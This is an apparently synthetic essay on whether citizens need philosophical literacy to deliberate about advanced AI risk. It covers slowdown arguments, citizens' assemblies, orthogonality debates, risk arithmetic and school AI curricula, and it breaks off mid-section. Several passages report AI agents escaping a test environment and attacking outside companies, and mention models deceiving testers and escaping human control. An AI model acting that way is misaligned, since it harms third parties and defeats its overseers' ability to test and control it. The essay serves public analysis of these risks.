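# Philosophical literacy and public deliberation about advanced AI

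## What philosophical literacy and public engagement mean

In public deliberation about advanced AI, ordinary citizens learn about the most capable AI systems, debate them and tell governments or companies what should happen next. Advanced AI includes today's frontier systems and hypothetical, more capable ones, including machines that would outperform humans at most tasks. In 2026, the question of whether companies should slow the development of frontier AI reached a mass audience in the United States. Pollsters asked about it in several forms, and 64% of adults told the survey centre AP-NORC that AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

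Researchers can work on the technical part of the question. The rest concerns what people value, how much risk they should accept and who has the right to decide. Some people conclude that the public needs philosophical as well as technical education.

### The two parts of the question

The case for slowing that Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, put forward is a convenient one to take apart. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. Reduced to its steps, his argument runs roughly like this:

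1. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so their capabilities are growing much faster than before.
2. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the internet.
3. An extra year or two of safety work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.
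4. So companies must slow down.

The premises are claims about how the world is. Researchers can dispute them with measurements, and someone who knows nothing about AI will struggle to judge them. But the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because slowing down also has a downside. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. If he is right about the cures, people may also die because of the delay. The argument therefore needs another premise, that a lower chance of catastrophe is worth the wait. This premise is normative, which means it says what is good, right or acceptable rather than what is the case.

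People can also agree on every probability and still disagree about where the burden of proof lies, and no experiment will settle that disagreement. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the largest models. Its signatories held that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable (text from Longterm Wiki's copy). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes nearly the opposite position. He believes that safe development is possible, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Doubt is a reason to wait under the letter's rule, while under Amodei's, work continues more slowly unless doubt becomes a belief that safe development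 isn't possible.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A hijacked internet and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which Amodei fears in the near term, would be a disaster but not an existential one. The distinction matters because people who give special weight to extinction will want different facts from people who do not. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits it is meant to. This is mostly an engineering problem, but choosing the goals and limits is not. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directs the US government to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, so the phrase may now refer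 to quite ordinary software in a federal document.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives reasons to think that careful discussion of risk does not cover the philosophical questions as well. Some ethical considerations do not concern consequences, such as promises and rights, which can matter whatever the outcome. Where consequences do matter, people still have to decide how to evaluate them. Some harms have already happened, so "risk" is the wrong word for them. The entry treats technical safety as highly important work that is closely related to ethics but distinct from it.

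### AI literacy and philosophical literacy

AI literacy is the knowledge and skills people need to use, understand and judge AI systems. It includes knowing that a model's behaviour comes from an automated training process, rather than from engineers writing it line by line, and that the results can surprise those engineers. Philosophical literacy is the ability to identify and reason about the concepts, values and assumptions in a dispute, together with knowledge of the main positions on them. A reader who finds the missing premise in Amodei's argument is using philosophical literacy.

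A person can have a lot of technical knowledge and little philosophical literacy, or the reverse. An engineer may be able to explain training in detail without noticing that "we cannot stop progress" assumes a judgement about what counts as progress. A moral philosopher may know several theories of acceptable risk but not whether anyone could verify a slowdown in AI development. The difference is clearest in questions about moral status, which a being has if its interests count morally for its own sake. Knowing how a chatbot produces sentences is relevant to whether it has such interests, but does not settle what would count as having them.

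None of this yet proves that people need philosophy lessons. Most adults weigh risks and argue about fairness without having taken a course, and perhaps they do it well enough.

### Informing, consulting and deliberating

"Public engagement" is a loose phrase for at least three activities.

Informing the public means that experts, companies or officials explain and citizens listen. Anthropic's published risk reports are an example. Much informing relies on what scholars call the deficit model, the assumption that public worry about a technology comes from ignorance and that more information will remove it. That assumption could be false, since a person who learns more about AI may end up more worried.

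Consulting the public means asking people what they think and recording their answers, as in a poll or a government's call for comments. Respondents rely on what they already know, often answer in seconds, and nobody challenges their answers.

In public deliberation, people receive information, hear competing arguments and respond to one another before giving a judgement. They may change their minds, and they have to give reasons for their judgement to people who disagree.

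Online privacy is a familiar case in which informing and consulting people has failed. Websites use notices to tell users about data collection and ask for their consent. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that these notices are long, legalistic and constant, and that studies have found users neither informed nor in control. It proposes letting a randomly chosen group study the issue properly and decide on conditions for everyone else. The paper acknowledges that this proposal is speculative, but the problem it describes also applies to AI policy, where a person can receive all the information and give a recorded answer without having thought about the matter.

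### How a mini-public works

A group of this kind is called a mini-public. Its members are chosen by lottery, learn about an issue, discuss it and report their conclusions. The lottery is called sortition, and organisers usually adjust it so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and education. Kyi and colleagues trace the idea to ancient Athens and its revival to the 2010s, when prominent cases included Irish bodies on same-sex marriage, abortion and gender equality. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, counted 733 such processes between 1986 and October 2023, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. The count shows that the method is no longer unusual, but DemocracyNext exists to promote these assemblies, so its remark that they are "proven to work" needs independent support.

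Details vary. The usual sequence is this:

1. Organisers send invitations to a large random sample. Suppose they write to 10,000 people and 400 accept. A second draw then picks perhaps 100 of the 400, balanced by age, sex, education and region.
2. Members receive a briefing, in writing and in introductory talks, so that nobody starts from nothing.
3. Experts and interested parties appear before the members and take their questions.
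4. Members talk in small groups, with facilitators who try to stop the most confident people from doing all the talking.
5. The group drafts recommendations, usually votes on them, and hands them to whoever commissioned the process.

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several sessions and writes recommendations. Small ones are called citizens' panels or juries. In a deliberative poll, randomly selected participants are also briefed and discuss the issue, but they don't write a joint report. Instead, researchers survey them before and after to measure how their opinions changed.

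This process has at least two weak points. The 9,600 people who declined in the example may differ from the 400 who accepted, and balancing the group by age and education does not correct for a difference in, say, interest in technology. The organisers also choose the question, the briefing and the experts, which gives them a lot of power when the topic is AI, because the experts disagree and many work for the companies under discussion. A panel asked only "how should we manage the risks of AI?" has no clear opportunity to answer that nobody should build it.

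The hearings matter most for philosophical literacy. They have an obvious place for someone who can explain how models work, but the members get help with burdens of proof or the interests of future people only if the organisers thought to invite someone who could give it, rather than trusting the members to manage among themselves.

### How the question reached the public

For years this was a discussion among specialists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the first publications on robot and machine ethics to the early 2000s, the first conference on AI ethics to 2012 and the first books on superintelligence to 2014. It also says that superintelligence seems a more central problem to people in affluent and peaceful societies, which is a reason not to treat the public as a single group.

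The 2023 letter addressed a wider audience, largely in philosophical terms. One of its questions was "Should we develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us?" Its signatories added that such decisions should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". In October 2025 another statement went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably and strong public buy-in. These conditions match the two parts of the question fairly well, although "buy-in" could mean anything from a favourable poll to a long deliberation.

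In the summer of 2026, people inside the industry took up the theme. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signatures a day after publication and noted endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement had 1,324 signatures by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it.

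The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. This request was narrower than the headlines about a slowdown suggested. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they did not call for a stop or a pause. They wanted the option to slow down because, they argued, competition prevents any single company or country from doing so alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline, where each party gains by racing whatever the others do, but all of them may end up worse off. In a 4 September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws pressed the companies to coordinate on pace.

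Amodei's essay followed the same month. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. He stated that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that AI development needs to be paced, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

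President Trump opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China. On 29 September he and six AI companies nevertheless signed a White House accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. According to Business Standard, the accord has four layers: technical controls within the company, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. None of the four layers gives citizens a role, so at this stage the accord improves corporate supervision without opening the question to public judgement.

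In November, after the midterm elections, Amodei's second essay outlined principles for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, while calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In the elections, held on 3 November, voters favoured limits on data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs, in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), a report for the election reference site Ballotpedia. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took the elections as a sign that voters want a pause on AI itself in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026). The data-centre results alone cannot show this, because a vote against a data centre could reflect fear of extinction, but also a dislike of noise or higher electricity bills. A proposed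 global citizens' assembly on the pace of AI would at least put the question directly.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Judging whether the midterm votes reveal a wish for a pause requires judging what votes can support as evidence. The same difficulty comes up throughout the subject, where claims about philosophical education and public deliberation draw on several kinds of study.

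| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Whether a conclusion follows, and which premises it needs | Whether factual premises are true, or whether anyone will be persuaded |
| Document analysis | What a curriculum, letter or policy contains | What people learn from it or do about it |
| Studies of teaching | Whether students improve on a test after a course | Whether the skill carries over to a public dispute years later |
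| Opinion polls | How a population answers a given wording at a given time | How firmly people hold the view, and what they would think after reflection |
| Survey experiments | Whether one text or wording changes answers more than another | Whether the change lasts outside the survey |
| Measured deliberations | How far opinions move between the start and the end | Which ingredient moved them, unless the study has suitable comparison groups |
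| Case reports | What happened in one process, and how officials responded | What would have happened without it |

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen respondents different texts or wordings and compare the answers. Random assignment guards against selection effects, which are differences between groups that come from who joined them rather than what was done to them. If philosophy graduates reason better than other graduates, the courses may have taught them to, or people who already reasoned well may have chosen philosophy. Similarly, if members of a citizens' panel leave it more interested in AI policy than their neighbours are, they may have been more interested before they joined.

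## The argument that citizens need philosophy to judge AI risk

Written out in numbered steps, the argument for teaching the public philosophy looks like this:

1. Citizens should have a real say in decisions about the risks of advanced AI.
2. Those decisions rest on conceptual and normative premises as well as empirical ones.
3. Technical findings cannot settle the conceptual and normative premises by themselves.
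4. People who cannot spot such premises, or reason about them, will judge them badly or let somebody else settle them unnoticed.
5. Many citizens lack this ability, and education can give it to them.
6. Therefore the public needs philosophical as well as technical education.

An empirical premise is a claim about how the world is, and a conceptual premise is a claim about what a word such as "goal", "intelligence" or "mind" covers. Worked examples can test premises 2 and 3. But premises 4 and 5 are empirical claims about what people can do and learn, and someone who accepts everything philosophers say about AI could still find them false.

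Premise 1 is more about democracy than about AI. In *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer*, John Palfrey argues that popular sovereignty assumes each person can compare proposals and reach an informed conclusion, and that AI cannot decide "which outcomes are worth pursuing". Palfrey is president of the MacArthur Foundation, which funds work on AI and democracy. A sceptic could answer that citizens are mostly glad to let experts approve medicines and certify aircraft. But the experts who approve medicines apply a standard of acceptable risk set by law and politics, while the standard for a global catastrophe caused by AI is still disputed. People who would rather leave AI risk to officials also still have to choose those officials. So premise 1 holds at least in a weak form, in which citizens have to judge the people who make the decisions, even if they don't make the decisions themselves.

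### Sorting the steps of an argument for catastrophe

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne analyse a two-premise argument that AI threatens humanity, but the claims in a longer version are easier to sort. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) makes three claims in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. The first is that machines could be vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to seize control of the world. The second is that people could build such machines in the not-too-distant future. The third is that unless developers align such a machine with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

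Like Amodei's case for slowing down, this argument can support action only if it includes normative premises. Here, those premises are that the outcome would be terrible and that the chance of it is too large to accept.

| Step | Kind of premise | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines could far exceed humans in the abilities needed to take control | Empirical, with a conceptual part | Progress in AI; whether thinking is information processing that a computer can do |
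| People could build them fairly soon | Empirical | Measured trends in AI capabilities |
| Without alignment, such a machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Conceptual and empirical | The meaning of "goal" and "intelligence"; laboratory tests and incidents |
| Losing control permanently would be a catastrophe | Normative | What makes the future worth having, and for whom |
| The chance of this is too high to accept | Normative, applied to an empirical estimate | How to weigh small chances, future people and consent |

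Philosophers have argued most about the third step. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) explains that this puts Bostrom close to David Hume, who thought that skill in choosing means is compatible with any end, and at odds with Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that moral insight might come with the capacity to reason. If Parfit and Singer are right, a much more intelligent machine could also behave better.

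The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the standard argument relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". Instrumental intelligence is the ability to reason in the service of any given goal. General intelligence is broader, and a machine that had it could presumably assess whether its goals were worth pursuing. They hold that the argument needs general intelligence to make the machine superhuman and instrumental intelligence to make its goals arbitrary, and they tentatively conclude that nobody can repair it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This reply seems right to the extent that a machine can take over the world by being very good at planning, without assessing whether it should.

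The claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek power has a similar gap. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which discusses philosophers who have challenged the claim, nobody has a satisfactory general formalisation of it or a formal argument for it. The claim sounds obvious because power is useful for nearly everything, and it may be true, but it hasn't been proven.

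Citizens probably need less of this philosophy than philosophers would like. Häggström also relies on a growing body of experiments in which existing AI systems misbehave despite their developers' efforts. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems. People don't have to choose between Hume and Parfit to see from such cases that a capable machine can behave badly. Conceptual questions matter again when people extrapolate from these cases to stronger models. Whether a chatbot's misconduct in a test reveals a lasting goal, which a stronger model would pursue more effectively, depends partly on what one means by a goal.

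Philosophy is harder to avoid in the last two steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joseph Carlsmith includes a separate premise that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. He loosely defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, so deciding whether an event qualifies requires a view about value. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition Carlsmith follows, counts any new kinds of moral agent that humans give rise to as part of "humanity". A future with thriving machines and no people could then be less than a total loss, which a reader might not expect.

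AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, which is critical of this way of thinking, reports that Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes used "x-risk" for threats to Earth-originating intelligent life, including AIs, and a separate term, "hx-risk", for threats to humans. A citizen who hears an expert say that a policy "reduces existential risk" might therefore reasonably ask whose existence the expert means. Émile Torres's paper *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025) is about the badness of extinction, a question whose answer most people would consider obvious.

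To show that people must decide how much risk is acceptable, Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but nobody would object if the risk were one in 10^30, so the acceptable limit must be somewhere in between. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of human extinction by AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström does not state his, but says it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages.

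He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely extinct than alive after 35 releases.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Häggström thinks this figure deserves very serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Taken literally, the method could make it wrong to cross the street, since that also has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global disaster.

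### A slowdown with invented numbers

Suppose two citizens, Ruth and Owen, agree on every fact about a proposed five-year slowdown in AI development. The numbers are invented. The slowdown would cut the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by one percentage point. It would also delay cures that would save 20 million lives a year, about a third of the world's annual deaths.

- Going on costs 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million expected deaths.
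- Slowing down costs 5 times 20 million, or 100 million deaths.

Ruth counts only people alive now. On her view, slowing down leads to 20 million more deaths than it prevents, so she wants to continue.

Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses it to reach a much more startling result. He supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400 years, the figure for someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it immediately carries a probability x of killing everyone, then life expectancy rises as long as

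(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This threshold marks when a gamble raises average life expectancy, but a person can decline such a gamble without miscalculating. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. When he allows for this caution, and for the possibility that safety research makes waiting worthwhile, the best policy often includes a delay. In most of his simpler models, the delay is a single-digit number of years or zero. He adds that the analysis does not by itself imply particular policies, and he warns in his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that an overall judgement would have to include other important factors. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as a case for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

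Owen counts future generations too. If everyone dies, nobody is born afterwards, whereas a five-year delay in cures makes almost no difference to people living centuries from now. For Owen to favour the slowdown, extinction has to count as the loss of more than 10 billion lives, because 1% of 10 billion is 100 million. Eight billion people are already alive, so he needs to count only another 2 billion future people, fewer than will be born over the next few generations. Häggström quotes a conservative estimate by Bostrom of 10^16 potential future people on this planet. On that estimate, Owen could value each future person at one millionth of a living one and still prefer to slow down.

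Bostrom also supplied the classic argument for Owen's side, in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He calculated that each year of delay in developing advanced technology means an enormous number of lives are never lived. He concluded that standard utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing, should nonetheless care about making development safe rather than fast, because extinction would prevent all future lives. The two papers are consistent because they count different people. Readers can also know Owen's argument well and reject it, as the title of a forum post, *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, shows. Ruth might ask who suffers a loss when someone is never born.

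Their neighbour Leila thinks both of them are asking the wrong question. In her view, a company may not expose her children to a risk of death without asking, however many strangers it hopes to cure. She would object in the same way to a surgeon who killed one patient to give the organs to five others. Changing the numbers won't persuade her, because she rejects weighing the lives saved against the lives put at risk.

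Leila's position also has difficulties. Häggström discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that informed consent, as doctors understand it, includes a right to opt out. If every person on Earth had this right, one refusal could stop any large project, and most of the technological progress that made societies rich would never have happened. Without that right, "consent" no longer has its medical meaning. Ruth can add that patients waiting for a cure have not consented to the delay. Leila may reply that killing people is worse than failing to save them, but this is another normative premise, and it is disputed.

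Häggström's solution is collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held. Under collective consent, Leila would be consulted but would not have the veto she wanted.

More engineering lectures won't resolve this disagreement, since the three neighbours already agree on the engineering. This supports premises 2 and 3, but the facts still matter. If the slowdown cut the risk by three percentage points instead of one, it would prevent 240 million expected deaths and Ruth would change sides. She would break even at a cut of 1.25 points, and nobody can measure the risk from advanced AI anywhere near that precisely.

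Ruth's answer also depends on counting lives rather than years of life. Suppose the cures would give each patient 10 more years, while extinction would take 40 years from everyone. The slowdown would then lose 1 billion years of life and save 3.2 billion, so she should support it. If the cures would end ageing, as Bostrom imagines, someone who dies of disease and someone killed by AI would both lose centuries, so her original answer would hold.

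The example also supports premise 4, but only in part. Someone who hears only "80 million against 100 million" may think the numbers are enough to decide the matter and not notice the choice to leave out future people. But it took only a few paragraphs to point this out, which suggests that a good briefing could make people aware of the choice without a course in ethics.

### Philosophical vertigo and the limits of explaining the machine

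A stronger case for premise 4 comes from psychiatry. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026), in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, argue that AI is unsettling people's basic assumptions, and that knowing how it works offers little protection. In what they call "philosophical vertigo", people rapidly revise their ideas of what kinds of beings exist, stop agreeing on which sources and evidence to trust, and feel that everything is urgent because an enormous change is about to happen.

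The paper describes two routes to this condition. One is public talk about AI, such as advertisements, warnings about deepfakes and conversations with relatives, which can reach even a household that never uses a chatbot. The other is long private conversation with a chatbot, which may change how a person forms beliefs as well as what they believe. The most extreme examples are clinical cases in which chatbots encouraged users' delusions. The paper treats these cases as the most visible part of something much more widespread, but this is a hypothesis.

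Pollak and colleagues think the obvious remedy, reminding people that these systems are just machines that predict text, fails because humans readily detect agency and respond to social cues, even when they know they are dealing with a computer. They cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In another, telling children that a robot lacked human psychological capacities reduced some of their human-like perceptions of it and some measures of trust, but did not affect how close they felt to it.

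This evidence does not fully support the conclusion. An explanation did have some effect in the robot study, but all of the evidence concerns reactions to a particular machine or message. A person could feel close to a chatbot and still judge the risk of catastrophe well. The connection to AI policy is more plausible when the policy depends on whether machines have minds, as some adults already believe.

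The paper's remedy is "philosophical corrigibility". In AI safety, corrigibility is a system's disposition to tolerate or even assist correction by its operators. The human version is "clarity about the conditions under which our beliefs will be open to revision". It includes tolerating uncertainty and recognising when people disagree because they interpret a matter in different reasonable ways rather than because someone is ignorant. Pollak and colleagues place it between refusing to revise any category and despairing that no standard is defensible. Owen would show it if he could say what would lead him to give less weight to future people and was still willing to vote on his present view.

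They call basic philosophical understanding a civic competence and insist that everyone must acquire it. They argue that citizens cannot leave this work to philosophers in the way that most people can accept what experts agree on in science. They would still like society to give philosophers more visible platforms. As evidence that people can learn the skill, they cite school philosophy programmes (whose results need separate examination), training against misinformation and psychotherapy. None of these tests philosophical corrigibility itself, and the paper offers no such test. The paper discloses that Shanahan is an employee and shareholder of Google's parent company, and that Pollak and Morrin have received OpenAI funding to study psychological harms from AI. These ties do not obviously bias its argument in one direction.

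### Five disagreements under the evidence

Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* supports premise 3 more directly. It claims that nobody has seen superintelligence or a fully automated economy, so the available evidence does not determine what to conclude about them, and people fill the gap with philosophy, political instinct or group loyalty. The disagreements are these:

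- **Consciousness.** Functionalists judge a system by what it does, so the right kind of computer program could be conscious. Biological naturalists think that consciousness depends on being alive.
- **Governance.** Some people want rules before the harm occurs, because it may be irreversible. Others want institutions to learn from specific harms, because nobody can predict the technology well enough to write good rules.
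- **Alignment.** On one view, intelligence and goals are independent. On another, models trained on human writing absorb human norms along with everything else.
- **Discovery.** AI may be able to produce new explanations, or it may only recombine existing ones.
- **Work.** Machines may complement human workers or replace them.

The list is useful, but "every AI argument" is an overstatement. We will eventually learn a lot about the last item from employment figures. Evidence on discovery is already arriving. Palfrey mentions an OpenAI model that in September 2026 took less than a week to solve a mathematical problem that had stumped scientists for decades. Each new result makes it harder to maintain that AI merely extends existing work, though a determined sceptic can still say so of this solution. Data seem much less likely to settle the questions about consciousness and governance.

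The institute also observes that certain opinions tend to go together. People with precautionary instincts about governance often believe that intelligence and goals are independent, although neither view implies the other. The institute attributes this to temperament, for example whether someone sees uncertainty as a reason to act or to wait, but it gives no figures for how often such views coincide. If the institute is right, noticing the pattern might help people tell which of their views they reached by reasoning. But the pattern might also mean that a philosophy course mainly gives people better arguments for views they already held because of their temperament. The institute runs fellowships and seminars for "philosopher-builders", so it has some interest in the more hopeful reading.

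### Principles for the process instead of lessons for the public

Bernard Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, thinks that political philosophers should work out, before citizens start talking, what conditions a deliberation must meet to count as democratic. Reber, a political philosopher at France's national research centre, is sceptical of public intellectuals who speak on every subject, and names Jean-Paul Sartre as an example to avoid.

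Reber's project, Democratic Commons, studies how language models could help with public participation, for instance by translating or summarising what citizens say. The project needed standards for judging whether the models do this fairly. Reber started from a large international effort to measure democracy and found that its list of principles left out pluralism and responsibility. His five principles are participation, political and ethical pluralism, responsibilities, deliberation, and agreements and disagreements. He divides them into nineteen indicators, many of which are questions an organiser could ask about a real event, such as whether participants justify their claims, whether positions change, and whether disagreements are recognised as legitimate.

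One indicator is whether all the ethical and political positions have been identified. The organiser of a citizens' panel on the slowdown could use it to check the briefing. If the briefing offered only the two totals of expected deaths, it would build in Ruth's view and leave out Owen's, and Leila would have to invent hers on the spot. The organiser would notice this by applying the indicator, and the members would not need to have studied anything.

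Reber's approach therefore challenges premise 5. Perhaps the process needs philosophical literacy somewhere, but not in every participant. Pollak and colleagues would object that nobody can revise another person's beliefs for them, and most citizens will never sit on a panel. They will encounter the question in an advertisement or at the ballot box, where no organiser has checked anything. Someone also has to choose the principles, and Reber acknowledges that democracy is itself a contested concept. His indicators still need testing in practice. For panels and assemblies, though, a checklist for a few organisers is far cheaper than educating a population, and should probably come first.

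### Objections and replies

The argument repeats the deficit model, which the sociologist Brian Wynne criticised. His best-known case concerned sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Rain had carried radioactive caesium onto their hills, and the authorities restricted sheep sales. Scientists at first expected the problem to pass within weeks, but they had relied on knowledge of a different kind of soil, and the restrictions lasted for years. The scientists had also overlooked what the farmers knew about the land and the animals. Wynne argued that the farmers' distrust was a reasonable judgement about the institutions advising them.

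Saying that the public lacks philosophy may repeat the mistake of saying that it lacks facts. The vertigo paper is open to this objection because it treats outright refusal to revise one's categories as a failure that people should avoid. But someone who insists that no computer program could ever be a person may have thought about it carefully.

The best reply is that the deficit model predicts agreement, whereas philosophical education need not produce it. A fair test of anyone who recommends such education is whether they would still do so if educated citizens rejected their view of AI. Wynne's case also gives the argument some support, because the farmers noticed that a confident forecast depended on an unstated assumption about soil. Philosophical literacy is meant to achieve something close to this, though the farmers could do it without formal training in philosophy.

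One objection is that the argument is elitist. If people need philosophy to judge AI risk, then those without it seem to have a weaker claim to be heard, and they would disproportionately be people with less education, who already have less influence. This would be a good objection to making people pass a philosophy exam before they could take part, but the argument calls for a right to be taught philosophy. The current situation isn't egalitarian either, because few people know how to argue about existential risk, and many of them work for the companies concerned.

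The objection is stronger on practical grounds, because people have unequal time to study. Salem Lahlou (2025), in *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, argues that AI already overwhelms people and institutions with information. Lahlou also says that AI now forces societies to confront questions they have long put off, including which existential risks are acceptable. An overloaded public may be unable to address that question, and having to read moral philosophy would give people even more to absorb.

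Philosophers disagree with one another. After centuries of debate about whether reason leads to morality, both Hume's view and Parfit's still have defenders, so it is unclear why philosophers' methods would help anyone else decide about AI.

This objection would defeat the argument if the aim were to give citizens the right answers. A more modest aim is to show them which answers are available and what each one commits them to. Philosophers sometimes make this kind of progress. Müller and Cannon identified a word with two meanings, and the reply to them clarified which meaning the argument needs. A voter who learns that thoughtful people disagree about future generations has a reason to distrust anyone who presents the matter as simple. A philosophically educated public would still disagree about the slowdown and have to vote on it.

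The public may need better technical estimates more than it needs philosophy. Ruth, for example, would change her mind if the risk reduction were 1.3 points instead of 1. Michael Nielsen (2025) offers some support for this view in a talk on why thoughtful, well-informed people disagree so strongly about existential risk from superintelligence. He thinks many of them wrongly dismiss the whole danger because they find it implausible that an AI would escape human control. In his view, the deeper problem is that superintelligence would give people enormous power and make dangerous technologies easier to create. This disagreement is largely about what will happen, and a clear explanation might resolve it.

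Better facts would help, but they may not arrive before a decision has to be made. Häggström argues that no finite set of safety tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a sufficiently capable model may deceive its testers. If he is right, someone has to decide what to do without knowing how likely harm is, and the main question becomes who bears the burden of proof. His answer, close to that of the 2023 open letter, is that developers must show convincingly, before release, that the risk is small. Even with better tests to show whether a company had met that standard, people would still have to decide whether to require it.

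Ordinary people can already reason about morality. They refuse the taxi driver's offer without having read any decision theory. They serve on juries, choose treatments for dying parents and argue about fairness at work. A ten-year-old could make Leila's objection from consent, and professional philosophers still take it seriously.

This is the most damaging objection to premise 5. The premise's defenders can reply that everyday competence developed in everyday cases, and that intuition is a poor guide to a one-in-a-million chance of extinction or to the interests of 10^16 people who may never exist. They are partly right, since someone who accepts a 2% risk for one model may not see how the risk accumulates over the next 34. But that is a mistake in arithmetic, which a maths teacher could correct. This leaves philosophy a smaller set of unfamiliar questions, such as how much weight possible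 people deserve. Untrained judgement on these questions may be unstable, or it may be as good as anyone's. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who have studied such questions with similar people who have not.

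## What AI literacy programmes teach

Schools and employers already teach people about AI, and some of that teaching is called ethics. If it covered burdens of proof and the interests of future people, there would be little need for separate philosophy lessons. Governments and international bodies publish the documents that teachers and trainers work from, so the intended content is fairly easy to check. It is much harder to find out how the lessons affect people's opinions.

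### The European framework for schools

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD launched *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026), a common framework for primary and secondary schools also known as the AILit Framework. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft (Rowe, 2026). The framework will feed into PISA 2029, a round of the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, which gives schools a reason to take it seriously.

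It lists 19 competences, meaning things that pupils should understand and be able to do. Each comes at a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a classroom activity for each level. Counting every competence once, by its main subject, gives roughly this picture:

| Main subject | Competences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI | 8 | Getting useful feedback from a chatbot; deciding which steps of a task to give to AI |
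| Ethics and effects on society | 7 | Biased data; energy use; copyright |
| How AI works and how people build it | 4 | Choosing training data; testing a system against set criteria |
| Machine minds, moral status or existential risk | 0 | None |

The count depends on how borderline cases are classified. Improving AI systems for human well-being, for example, is partly ethics and partly design. Rowe also explains that ethical questions are part of all the competences rather than a separate topic, so a strict count understates the ethical content.

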